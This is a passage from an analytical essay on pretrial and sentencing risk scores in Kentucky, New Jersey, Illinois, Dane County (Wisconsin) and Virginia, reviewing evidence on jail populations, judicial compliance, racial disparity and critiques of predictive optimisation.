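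Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the effects of HB 463 in more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reports that, in the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. Yet the share who got out of jail before trial rose only slightly. Many defendants who face money bail manage to pay it, so dropping the requirement saves them money without changing where they wait for trial. Missed court dates and pretrial crime, the outcomes the score was meant to predict, also rose.

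By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial effect on bail decisions had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Kentucky had replaced the score in July 2013, but the new tool did not restore the early gains. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median Kentucky judge set no money bail for 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, although the law recommended this for all of them. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that nearly 60% of all cases in the state were subject to money bail, with wide differences from place to place.

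These results give reason to doubt that the simulated gains from New York would be achieved in practice, since the simulations assumed that judges would follow the model in every case. In Kentucky, judges mostly did not follow even a simple recommendation written into law.

### Equal scores, unequal bail

Before HB 463, lower-risk Black and White defendants in Kentucky were about equally likely to avoid money bail. An earlier version of the same paper, Albright (2024), found that the recommendation raised that chance by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. From a starting rate of 32%, these increases would bring the share of lower-risk defendants without money bail to about half for White defendants and 41% for Black defendants. Both groups were better off, but a racial gap had opened between people with identical scores.

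The score accounted for only part of the overall racial gap in money bail. Black defendants scored 6.4 on average and White defendants 5.3, mainly because of past failures to appear and past convictions. If every judge had followed the recommendation exactly, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than White defendants to avoid money bail, rather than the actual 9.3.

Most of the racial gap between people with equal scores came from differences between judges. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties. In more than half of the counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few the share exceeds 30%. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for every 10-point difference in that share. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded, the racial gap shrank by 75% and was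 no longer statistically significant.

Stevenson's results agree. Judges in whiter areas released more people after the law, and she found no remaining change in racial disparity once she accounted for separate trends in each circuit court. This is not reassuring, because a state can treat Black and White defendants with the same score differently even if each judge treats them alike. Anyone who defines racial justice as equal treatment at equal risk has to decide whether that standard applies within a courtroom or across the state.

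It is less clear why judges responded differently. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may expect the recommendation to give them less political protection, but experience, local crime and competitive elections could also matter. The racial analysis is from the 2024 version, and the 2025 outline no longer includes a section on it.

### New Jersey: a new score and a new bail system

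New Jersey changed much more at once. A study of its jails on a single day in October 2012 found 1,547 people, 12% of the jail population, held before trial on bail of $2,500 or less. Rabner (2020), a lecture by the state's chief justice, describes that study as a catalyst for reform. The New Jersey Judiciary explains that judges had to set bail in most cases under the old system, so a dangerous defendant with money could pay and leave.

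Fixing both problems required an amendment to the state constitution as well as a statute. Since January 2017, prosecutors have been able to ask a judge to hold a high-risk defendant with no possibility of release. For nearly everyone else, judges use the PSA to help them choose release conditions instead of setting a bail amount. The law also set deadlines for indicting and trying people in jail. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation behind the PSA, quotes the state's public defender, Joseph Krakora, as saying that the parties supported the change for different reasons. His office wanted to free people whose poverty had kept them in jail on minor charges.

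The main results come from New Jersey's courts, and Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?* reports most of them. A later release from the state Judiciary gives the figures for small bail amounts.

| Measure | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| People in jail on one October day | More than 14,000 (2012) | More than 8,000 (2018) |
| Share of jail population held on bail of $2,500 or less | 12% (2012) | 4.6% (2018), 2.4% (2019) |
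| Average court appearance rate | 92.7% (2014) | 89.4% (2017) |
| Released defendants with a new indictable charge | 12.7% (2014) | 13.7% (2017) |

For every 100 people released, about one more than before faced an indictable charge (roughly what other states call a felony), and the average appearance rate fell by 3.3 percentage points. These changes are small compared with the roughly 40% fall in the jail population. But they are rates among released people, so if New Jersey released more defendants, the number of new offences could have risen proportionally more than the rate. The appearance rate later recovered, reaching 97.1% in 2020 according to a 2023 review by the New Jersey Judiciary, though the first year of the pandemic is a poor basis for comparison.

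It is harder to say how much of the fall in jailing the reform caused. The comparison starts more than four years before the law took effect, so it includes any earlier decline. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, which represents the bail industry, accepted the statistics but attributed much of the decline to changes in law enforcement. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019) at the research organisation MDRC provide stronger evidence in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, a study of the reform's early effects funded by Arnold Ventures. They found that the number of people who spent ten or more days in jail fell by a third, according to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*.

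The reform introduced the PSA together with limits on money bail, new powers of detention and deadlines for trial, so even a perfect estimate of the reform's effect would not measure the effect of the PSA alone. Quite possibly, most of the decline would have happened with a cruder score or none. Measuring the PSA's own effect requires a setting in which judges see the score in some cases and not in others, as in the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

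The deadlines can affect the jail population even if the risk score and the decisions about whom to detain stay the same. When admissions and stays are steady, the number of people in jail equals daily admissions multiplied by the average stay in days. A state that admits 50 people a day for an average of 160 days has 8,000 in jail. If court delays lengthen the average stay to 200 days, it has 10,000. The New Jersey Judiciary's *NJ Judiciary Releases 2021 Annual Criminal Justice Reform Report* (2022) attributes an increase in the jail population during the pandemic to courts taking longer to finish cases.

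### Illinois: no money bail at all

Illinois ended cash bail in 2023 under the Pretrial Fairness Act. Judges can release a defendant, with or without conditions, or order detention, but they can no longer make release depend on whether the defendant can pay.

Cook County, which includes Chicago, had already tried a score without this change in the law. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) reports that judges there departed from the score's recommendations 85% of the time and released far fewer people than recommended. A more accurate score would have been of little use because judges disregarded most of the recommendations.

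O'Connor (2026), in *Illinois ended cash bail. Who gets held before trial in 2026?*, finds that racial and economic disparities persist in Cook County after the end of cash bail, particularly among people charged with possessing guns. Cash bail cannot be the direct cause of the disparities that remain. Police discover illegal gun possession largely by stopping and searching people, so the racial mix of those charged depends partly on where officers search. If judges then treat the charge itself as a reason for detention, differences in policing can affect who is jailed.

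### A smaller burden or a smaller gap

New Jersey's jails held far fewer people of every race after the reform, but their racial composition hardly changed. The New Jersey Judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature* compared the jail population on one day in October 2018 with that on the same day in 2012. The jails held about 3,000 fewer Black people, 1,500 fewer White people and 1,300 fewer Hispanic people in 2018. Black people made up a little over half of the jail population in both years.

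Whether that counts as progress towards racial justice depends on how the term is defined. Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 Black defendants and 150 of 1,000 White defendants. It could halve detention in both groups, to 150 and 75, or keep the total at 450 and detain 225 from each group.

| Rule | Black defendants detained | White defendants detained | Ratio of rates | Black share of those detained |
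|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 300 | 150 | 2 | 67% |
| Half as much detention for each group | 150 | 75 | 2 | 67% |
| Equal rates, same total | 225 | 225 | 1 | 50% |

Halving detention (second row) doesn't change the ratio or the composition of the jail, but it keeps 150 Black defendants out of jail. The rule with equal rates (third row) keeps out only 75 and adds 75 White defendants to the jail. For a family with someone awaiting trial, the second row is better than the third. Halving detention also reduces the difference between the two rates from 15 percentage points to 7.5.

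People who care mainly about the total burden on Black communities should prefer the halving, unless the additional crime by released defendants outweighs the benefit to those communities. People who regard unequal detention rates as an injustice in themselves still have reason to be dissatisfied, because Black defendants remain twice as likely to be in jail. Both views are reasonable, and a more accurate score would not settle the disagreement.

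Kentucky's recommendation reduced the use of money bail for both racial groups but widened the gap between them. The law would look like a failure if judged by the ratio between the two groups' rates, but like a modest success if judged by the number of Black defendants spared money bail. Neither measure describes jail directly, since many of those defendants would have paid bail and been released.

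MDRC has planned a study of racial effects in New Jersey. Its description, *New Jersey Criminal Justice Reform Advancing Racial Equity (NJ CARE) Study*, says there is little rigorous evidence on whether pretrial reforms like New Jersey's improve racial equity.

### Are risk scores a reliable route to less jail?

By 2017, a quarter of Americans lived in a jurisdiction that used pretrial risk scores, up from a tenth four years earlier. Many supporters expected the scores to reduce incarceration. Green argues that the scores are an unreliable way to do so because a score does not determine how officials will use it.

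Much of Albright's evidence concerns changes to recommendations after a score is introduced. In New Jersey, after several people released while facing gun charges were arrested again, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. The state soon extended the practice to more offences. In 2017 the federal immigration agency, ICE, changed its own tool to recommend detention in every case. Albright cites Hausman (2024), which found that ICE's release rate fell by half after it removed recommendations to release, though the agency changed its predictions at the same time. Recommendations can presumably protect officials who detain people as well as judges who release them.

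Legislatures can also change the default. In *Testimony Opposed to A5189 S3777* (2023), the New Jersey Institute for Social Justice opposed a bill prompted by car thefts, arguing that it would move the presumption from release towards detention and that car theft was already falling.

Green also objects, more fundamentally, that a score treats danger as a trait of individuals. This makes jailing the riskiest people seem like the natural response, although better housing, health care or employment might prevent more crime. Scores can also make detention itself seem more legitimate. The Supreme Court upheld preventive detention only in 1987, over a dissent that called it incompatible with fundamental rights, and reformers who rely on scores now treat it as modern practice. They may therefore make the procedure fairer without persuading others that people should not be detained for crimes they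 have not committed.

Green judges reforms by whether they move towards a society without prisons. Many people who want much less detention would still detain someone who posed a serious risk of violence, so the objection that scores legitimise some detention would not persuade them. The argument about unreliability does not depend on wanting to abolish prisons. An opinion piece in The Hill reaches a similar conclusion from a more moderate position, pointing out that detention fell in New Jersey but rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after each adopted a score.

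Supporters reply that without scores, judges would rely on intuition, which is no more likely to reduce incarceration. *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, an opinion article in the legal news outlet Law360, argues that carefully analysed data are far better than gut instinct and that designers can build tools to reduce bias. It suggests that the real problem may be judges' "deep-seated reluctance to release". Some evidence indicates that judges are more comfortable releasing low-risk people when treatment is available nearby, so the article also calls for investment in treatment services.

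This is a fair defence of using scores, but accepting it means accepting much of Green's practical point. If judges are reluctant to release people because they fear blame, better information about risk will do little to change their decisions. Kentucky's recommendation addressed that fear more directly, and even its effect faded within five years. New Jersey restricted money bail and Illinois removed it, so judges there cannot simply return to using it as before. But they can still order detention, and prosecutors and legislators can press them to do so more often.

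## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomised trial of a pretrial score

Unlike New Jersey's reform, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, could isolate the effect of the PSA. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the officials who set bail there saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The county hoped the score would reduce crime, missed court dates, time in jail or racial disparity. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial and found no improvement in any of them.

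### From nine factors to a recommendation

The PSA's designers started with about 1.5 million cases from across the United States. According to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, they kept the 746,525 cases in which the defendant spent some time free before trial, and chose nine of 960 possible risk factors.

The score has separate formulas for missed court, new arrests and violent arrests. Factors that predict an outcome more strongly earn more points (Laura and John Arnold Foundation, *Public Safety Assessment*, 2016). For missed court, a defendant gets one point for a pending charge, one for any past conviction, one for a missed hearing more than two years ago, and either two for a single missed hearing in the past two years or four for more than one. Someone with a pending charge, a past conviction and one recent missed hearing has four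 points, which convert to a score of 4 out of 6. The raw totals range from 0 to 7 for missed court, 0 to 13 for new arrests and 0 to 7 for violent arrests (Stanford Law School, 2019).

Dane County's Decision Making Framework (DMF) is a table that combines the PSA's risk scores with the current charge. It recommends either a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return, or one of three levels of cash bail. The DMF contains the county's judgement about how much risk justifies requiring cash bail.

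### Hearings with and without the score

The trial covered people who were still in custody at their first court appearance. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that this excluded many people with minor charges, who could pay a standard amount and leave before any hearing. Court commissioners, rather than judges, ran the hearings.

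A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The commissioner and the lawyers on both sides got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them if the number was even, and no printout if it was odd. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number was next. In both groups the commissioner had a police account of the arrest, and often heard about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

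The commissioner then chose a signature bond or cash bail. As in Kentucky, people given cash bail do not always stay in jail, and some people with signature bonds do stay because another authority wants them held. The trial therefore tested the score's effect on bail decisions, and only indirectly its effect on detention.

### Small changes in decisions

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) analysed the first year of cases, with a year of follow-up. They used only each person's first case, which left 1,891 cases. The percentages below come from their published counts.

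| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, everyone | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Signature bond, women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Signature bond, men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Signature bond, non-white men | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Signature bond, white men | 75.9% | 73.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The averages barely changed, but decisions could still have improved if commissioners had become stricter with dangerous people and more lenient with everyone else. To check, Imai and colleagues estimated how each person would have behaved under each decision. They classed 67% of people as "safe", meaning they would attend court whatever the bail, and 20% as "risky", meaning they would miss court regardless. The other 13% would attend only if they faced cash bail. These estimates depend on the assumption that the records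 contain everything relevant that the commissioner knew. When the researchers allowed for some hidden information, the results changed little, though those for women became very uncertain.

For missed court dates and new crime, the score had little overall effect on decisions in any of these groups. For violent crime, it may have led to stricter decisions for the more dangerous men without affecting decisions for the safe ones, as its designers would want. For women, it seemed to encourage signature bonds at every level of risk, so it may not have helped commissioners distinguish dangerous women from safe ones.

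The gap between men and women in signature bonds grew from 5.5 to 12 percentage points. The data include only 400 women, so some of that growth may be chance, and Imai and colleagues call the evidence for more lenient treatment of women "suggestive". The gap between white and non-white men narrowed slightly, from 4.5 points to 3.3. Imai and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on racial fairness, which they define as equal treatment of people who would respond to bail in the same way. This definition is a form of equal treatment at equal risk and does not cover the total burden of bail on non-white residents.

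### When a recommendation is too severe

Imai and colleagues also asked which decisions would have been best. In their formula, a decision scores 1 if it is just strict enough to prevent an offence or a missed hearing, or if it gives a signature bond to someone who needs nothing stricter. It scores −c₀ if it is too lenient and 1 − c₁ if it is needlessly harsh.

Suppose that a share s of defendants would behave well on a signature bond, that cash bail would stop a share b from offending, and that the rest would offend either way. Giving all of them cash bail instead of signature bonds changes the average score by

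b(1 + c₀) − s c₁

People who would offend either way do not affect this comparison, however many there are. If 70 of every 100 defendants would behave well, cash bail would stop five from offending, and c₁ = 1, then cash bail for everyone is worthwhile only if c₀ is above 13. Preventing one offence would then have to outweigh the harm of 14 needless bail orders.

The researchers concluded that a signature bond was best for the vast majority of people, including most of those for whom the DMF recommended cash, unless an offence is much worse than needless harshness. This is a finding about utility, since the same scores, with the same AUC, could produce recommendations that are too harsh at one value of c₀ and too lenient at another. If the recommendations are too harsh, the county can rewrite the DMF without changing the PSA.

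### Commissioner, score, or both

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used an updated version of the same data to compare three systems: the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the printout, and the PSA's recommendation followed automatically. They count a decision as correct if it gives cash bail to someone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, or a signature bond to someone who would not. (They describe the update as slight, but the rate of missed court dates fell from 29% to 18%.)

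Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation avoids this problem when comparing commissioners with and without the printout. The two groups of defendants are alike, so the same share of each would behave well on a signature bond. Those who get one are seen to behave well, and the rest get cash bail needlessly. If the printout raises the share seen to behave well, it must lower the share given cash bail needlessly by the same amount.

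In the earlier counts, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and committed no new crime without the score, compared with 53.1% with it, so needless cash bail fell by 0.7 percentage points. The share who got a signature bond and committed a new crime fell by 1.1 points. Together these changes imply that mistakes fell by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics, which can narrow the margin, and also found no significant improvement.

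The score made only a small difference to how often commissioners agreed with it. They made the recommended choice in 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 76% when they saw it. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate with the score, but it is the rate without.)

Judging how the score would perform alone is harder, because no defendant's bail was set by the score alone. Cases where the score and the commissioner agree don't affect the comparison, because the decision is the same either way. Where the score recommended cash and the commissioner gave a signature bond, the outcome is on record. In the remaining 7% to 9% of cases, the commissioner imposed cash when the score recommended a signature bond, so the outcome under a signature bond is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the results under the most and least favourable assumptions about these defendants,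 which gives a range of estimates.

Even with that uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than the commissioner imposed, particularly for non-white defendants. It would not clearly have reduced the number of people wrongly given signature bonds. For violent crime, the score's overall error rate was significantly higher than the commissioner's.

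The ranking also depends on how harmful cash bail is judged to be. If c is the harm of one cash bail order, measured in offences prevented, the commissioner was clearly better than the score alone for violent crime when c was above about 0.26, and for missed court when c was above about 0.62. Below those values, neither was clearly better. The score alone was not clearly better at any value the researchers tried.

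These results are weaker evidence about predictive accuracy than they seem. The DMF recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners working without it imposed cash bail in 25%. When most people behave well, a stricter rule will require cash bail needlessly more often, even if it ranks people by risk just as accurately. The New York study avoided this problem by comparing judges and a model at the same jailing rate. Because violence is so rare, giving everyone a signature bond would almost certainly have had a lower error rate for violent crime than the commissioners did.

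Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in April 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its decisions were harsher than the commissioners' and more often mistaken. This is weak evidence about how current models would perform, since they are much more capable. The prompt also gave no figures for how often defendants offend or for how to weigh the two kinds of error, and the commissioners had information about each case that Llama 3 lacked.

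The researchers also looked for the best way to combine the commissioner's judgement with the score. For new crimes, the best simple rule was to show the commissioner the printout only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores for missed court and new arrests. This rule would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing the printout.

### The final results

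Both of those papers used early data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. The Access to Justice Lab's report on the full trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024), concluded that the score changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. More frequent use of bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

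Yet 28% of defendants in the group with the score were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Violence, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either, and the lab found no harm from the score.

Danser and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The tool has done better elsewhere. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) reports AUCs from 0.55 to 0.68, with values above 0.64 for all three outcomes in a Kentucky study of more than 168,000 cases. The Dane County comparison may also understate the score's accuracy, because it includes everyone who spent at least one day out of jail. If people with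 high scores spent longer in jail before release, they had less time to miss court or offend.

The other explanation is that cash bail hardly affects behaviour. The lab estimates that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, or on a small cash bail but not a larger one. If so, even a perfect forecast could have prevented few offences through bail decisions, though it could still have spared people needless cash bail.

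The second explanation applies only to cash bail. In Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, detaining people before trial substantially reduced both missed court dates and arrests before the case ended. A better score might therefore have more effect where officials decide directly whether to jail someone, although the later harm of jail would have to be weighed against any benefit.

### How far the null result reaches

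The trial involved one county and a small number of commissioners. The same commissioners decided cases with and without the PSA printout, and the PSA is simple enough to learn. If they began to apply its logic in cases without the printout, decisions in the two groups would have become more similar, hiding some of the score's effect. Imai and colleagues checked whether decisions depended on how many defendants had printouts on the previous hearing date, and found no sign of this. But the test could reliably detect only large effects, and it would miss gradual learning over months.

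The analyses also assume that the printout affected defendants only through the bail decision. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing at which the commissioner called the choice "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". That defendant heard that a score had helped him, but this probably had little effect on his later behaviour. Differences in supervision are a more serious concern. A timeline by MDRC (2023) indicates that the county's pretrial caseworkers got the scores for every assessed case only after the trial ended. If during the trial they had scores only for the group with printouts, they may have supervised the two groups differently.

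Little randomised evidence from elsewhere is available to compare with Dane County's. The lab planned a similar trial in Polk and Linn Counties, Iowa, with two years of randomisation and two of follow-up, according to a document published by Bleeding Heartland (2019), but the state cut it short. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, MDRC found that policy changes involving the PSA were associated with less cash bail and less detention, and with no rise in missed court dates or new charges. That study was not randomised, and it measured the whole package of changes rather than the PSA alone.

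Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review finds that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk assessment and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions only 7% of the time after seeing an algorithm's prediction. The review also describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges seemed to pay attention to useful details such as aggravating circumstances, while less successful ones jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Average results like Dane County's could hide such differences between judges.

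### The case against optimising for prediction

Raji and colleagues argue more broadly that accuracy "rarely translates straightforwardly" into better outcomes. They trace a chain from an organisation's policy to a prediction, the category it puts someone in, a decision and finally an outcome. In Dane County the printout changed decisions a little, but those changes hardly affected outcomes. Raji and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis had a reported AUC above 0.80 but missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside test. Imai and Ben-Michael are among the paper's co-authors, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

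Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, go further. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, and they make seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
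- The recorded outcome may differ from what people care about.
- The data may not match the place where officials use the tool.
- Social outcomes may be hard to predict by any method.
- Changes to an algorithm can't fix unequal performance between groups.
- A proper right of appeal would use up much of the promised saving.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

The PSA fits the definition only loosely because it is a short points system and a human makes the decision. Wang and colleagues accept that their criticism applies less strongly to such cases.

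The trial is the best evidence for the first objection. If the lab's estimate is right, about 95% of defendants would have behaved the same whatever bail they got, so knowing their risk was of little use for preventing offences. The weak link between scores and missed court dates is also consistent with the objections about mismatched data and the limits of prediction, but the trial can't show which explains it. The trial did not test appeals or attempts to game the score, and it found no change in racial fairness.

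The trial also does not show that commissioners should work without a score, since crime, jail time and racial fairness were about the same either way. In their interim report, Greiner and colleagues found that bail decisions varied less from case to case when commissioners saw the printout, a change some people would welcome.

The trial showed no clear benefit and no clear harm, so whether Dane County should keep the score depends largely on who has the burden of proof. The score can stay if critics must show that it does damage, but the trial provides little evidence for keeping it if supporters must show that it does some good, as Wang and colleagues' argument suggests. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years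 before the final results.

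## Virginia: risk scores in sentencing

Sentencing has more aims than a bail decision. Green (2018), in *"Fair" Risk Assessments*, lists four: incapacitation (stopping the offender from committing further crimes), deterring other people, rehabilitation, and just punishment. A recidivism score is mainly relevant to incapacitation. Green worries that judges who see a number for only one aim will give that aim more weight, which would change sentencing policy without public debate.

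Virginia was the first state to build a risk score into its sentencing guidelines to keep people out of prison, and researchers have compared sentences there before and after the change.

### Several aims, one prediction

Legal theorists disagree about whether future risk should affect punishment. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article about Virginia's judges, describes two opposing views. Retributivists think a sentence should depend only on blame for the past crime, while utilitarians justify punishment by the crime it prevents. Most schemes that use risk scores follow Norval Morris's compromise, limiting retributivism, in which blame sets the most severe sentence a court may impose and the court can consider risk within that limit.

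The formula for immediate utility has no term for blame. Let r(X) be the value of the deserved punishment that prison delivers, measured like c in crimes prevented. A court that cares about both blame and crime should imprison someone when

p(X) + r(X) ≥ c

Suppose c = 0.4. A 20-year-old has a 35% risk, but the court thinks he is only slightly to blame, so r = 0.02. A 40-year-old has a 25% risk and r = 0.2. Adding risk and r gives 0.37 for the younger defendant and 0.45 for the older one, so the court should imprison only the older defendant, even though the younger one is riskier. A better risk score would not measure r, just as it would not measure later harm. A researcher who looked only at risk would conclude that the court had made a mistake. This problem, called omitted payoffs, led Kleinberg and colleagues to study bail instead of sentencing.

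### Two scores with opposite purposes

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and directed a new sentencing commission to design a risk score to select them. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the version the state adopted in July 2002.

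This score covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommend jail or prison. It predicts a new felony conviction within three years of return to the community. The 2002 version counted the type of offence, sex, age, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms of adult incarceration added nine. If the total is below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation or, for someone facing prison, a shorter stay in jail.

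Virginia introduced a separate instrument for rape and sexual assault in 2001. It can only make the guidelines harsher, raising the top of the recommended sentence range by 50%, 100% or 300% depending on the score.

### Effects on sentences and crime

Stevenson and Doleac used the commission's records of felony sentences, matched to court files showing each defendant's race and any new charges. They first compared people just above and just below the cut-off, who were otherwise alike. Nonviolent offenders just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, though they diverted only 44% of the people it covered.

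To find the overall effect, the researchers compared defendants who were eligible for the score with those who were not, before and after Virginia adopted it. The later estimates in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) show incarceration rising by 1.0 percentage points, sentence length by 4%, and new felony convictions within three years by 0.8 points, but none of these changes differs significantly from zero. The 95% confidence interval for new convictions runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.9, so the score may have prevented a little crime but not much.

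Incarceration did not fall, because judges also reacted to an empty box. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest, although the state had meant the score only to reduce punishment.

The instrument for sexual offences reduced sentences for rape by about 24% on average, even though it could only recommend longer ones. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protects them if someone they treat leniently offends again. Albright made a similar argument about Kentucky's recommendation. Sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, but the state had also raised the bottom of the recommended range for that offence.

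As in Kentucky, the score's influence declined. Judges diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk nonviolent offenders in the early years and 35% to 40% later. *Assessing Risk* found that in fiscal year 2016 the rate ranged from 7% for one judge to 85% for another. One judge admitted paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Other judges wanted to use alternatives but had nowhere to send people. Judges imposed sentences without jail on 71% of low-risk offenders in the areas with the most treatment services, compared with 44% in the areas with the fewest.

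### Racial disparity

Under the 2002 score, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to count as low-risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Prior incarceration contributed most to the racial gap in scores, followed by employment status.

Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the statewide gap between Black and white defendants' sentences. Judges had been sentencing Black defendants more harshly before the score existed, so using it did not necessarily increase the disparity. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 12% rise in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the judges who seemed to respond most to the score, the relative rise was about 17%. Stevenson and Doleac treat this only as a warning sign, because they identified those judges imprecisely and the judges may have differed in other respects.

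### Why crime did not fall

One possible reason is that the score predicted poorly, with an AUC of 0.579. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which the larger studies of sentencing tools found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75, so Virginia's is near the bottom. But the people it covers resemble each other, which lowers any score's AUC, and a more complex model with many more inputs reached only 0.591. Among those who stayed out of jail, the tenth rated riskiest still had a reconviction rate about 14 percentage points higher than the tenth rated safest.

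With a gap of that size, modest changes in who goes to jail can't prevent much crime. Suppose that for every 100 defendants, the score led judges to jail three high-risk people instead of three low-risk ones. If their risks differed by 14 percentage points, about 0.4 fewer people per 100 would reoffend, which would be hard to detect even in a large study.

The evidence from Virginia suggests that prison did not cause as much later crime as it prevented. Defendants just above the cut-off, who got longer sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. The estimate looks too large to take literally, since crossing the cut-off sent only 6 more people in every 100 to jail or prison. The effect on new convictions was also not statistically significant. In Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, by contrast, later arrests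 offset the crime that detention prevented.

Stevenson and Doleac put more weight on a third explanation, that judges had aims other than preventing crime. The table compares defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. It also adjusts for a second risk estimate that the researchers built from more data, including race.

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
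| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Several of these departures look like mercy and the last looks like discrimination, but statistically each is a difference in punishment that measured risk does not explain. People judge them differently because they think youth, unlike race, can reduce blame.

### If judges had always followed the score

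Stevenson and Doleac also simulated full compliance. The results depend on what "compliance" means, because the worksheet has no rule for how lenient an alternative sentence should be or what to do with people above the cut-off. They test four versions in their appendix. In two of them, everyone above the cut-off gets the average sentence for their score and recommended range, which removes any leniency for youth or other personal traits. The figures are changes in the share of people incarcerated, in percentage points.

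| Low-risk people facing prison | People above the cut-off | All eligible defendants | Under-23s relative to older defendants | Black relative to white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incarceration | Actual sentence | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| 12 months in jail | Actual sentence | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| No incarceration | Average sentence | −7 | +16 | +1 |
| 12 months in jail | Average sentence | +5 | +11 | −2 |

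The published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the article also estimates that recidivism would have risen slightly, assuming that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score. Legislators who wanted to free up prison beds might reasonably have accepted that tradeoff.

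The figures for young people are relative to older defendants. Given that about 27% of eligible defendants were under 23, the first version would have reduced incarceration for both groups, by roughly 23 percentage points for older defendants and 10 for younger ones. The third version would have reduced it by about 12 points for older defendants and raised it by about 4 for younger ones. Much of the harm to young people thus comes from removing judges' discretion above the cut-off. A state could keep that discretion and still make diversion automatic below the cut-off.

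### Youth: a mistake or another aim?

Young people reoffend more often, so almost every risk score counts youth against them. Yet the law has long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Every state has a separate justice system for children, and several states have extended special treatment to people in their early twenties. The usual reasons are that young people are impulsive and easily influenced, and that many will stop offending as they mature.

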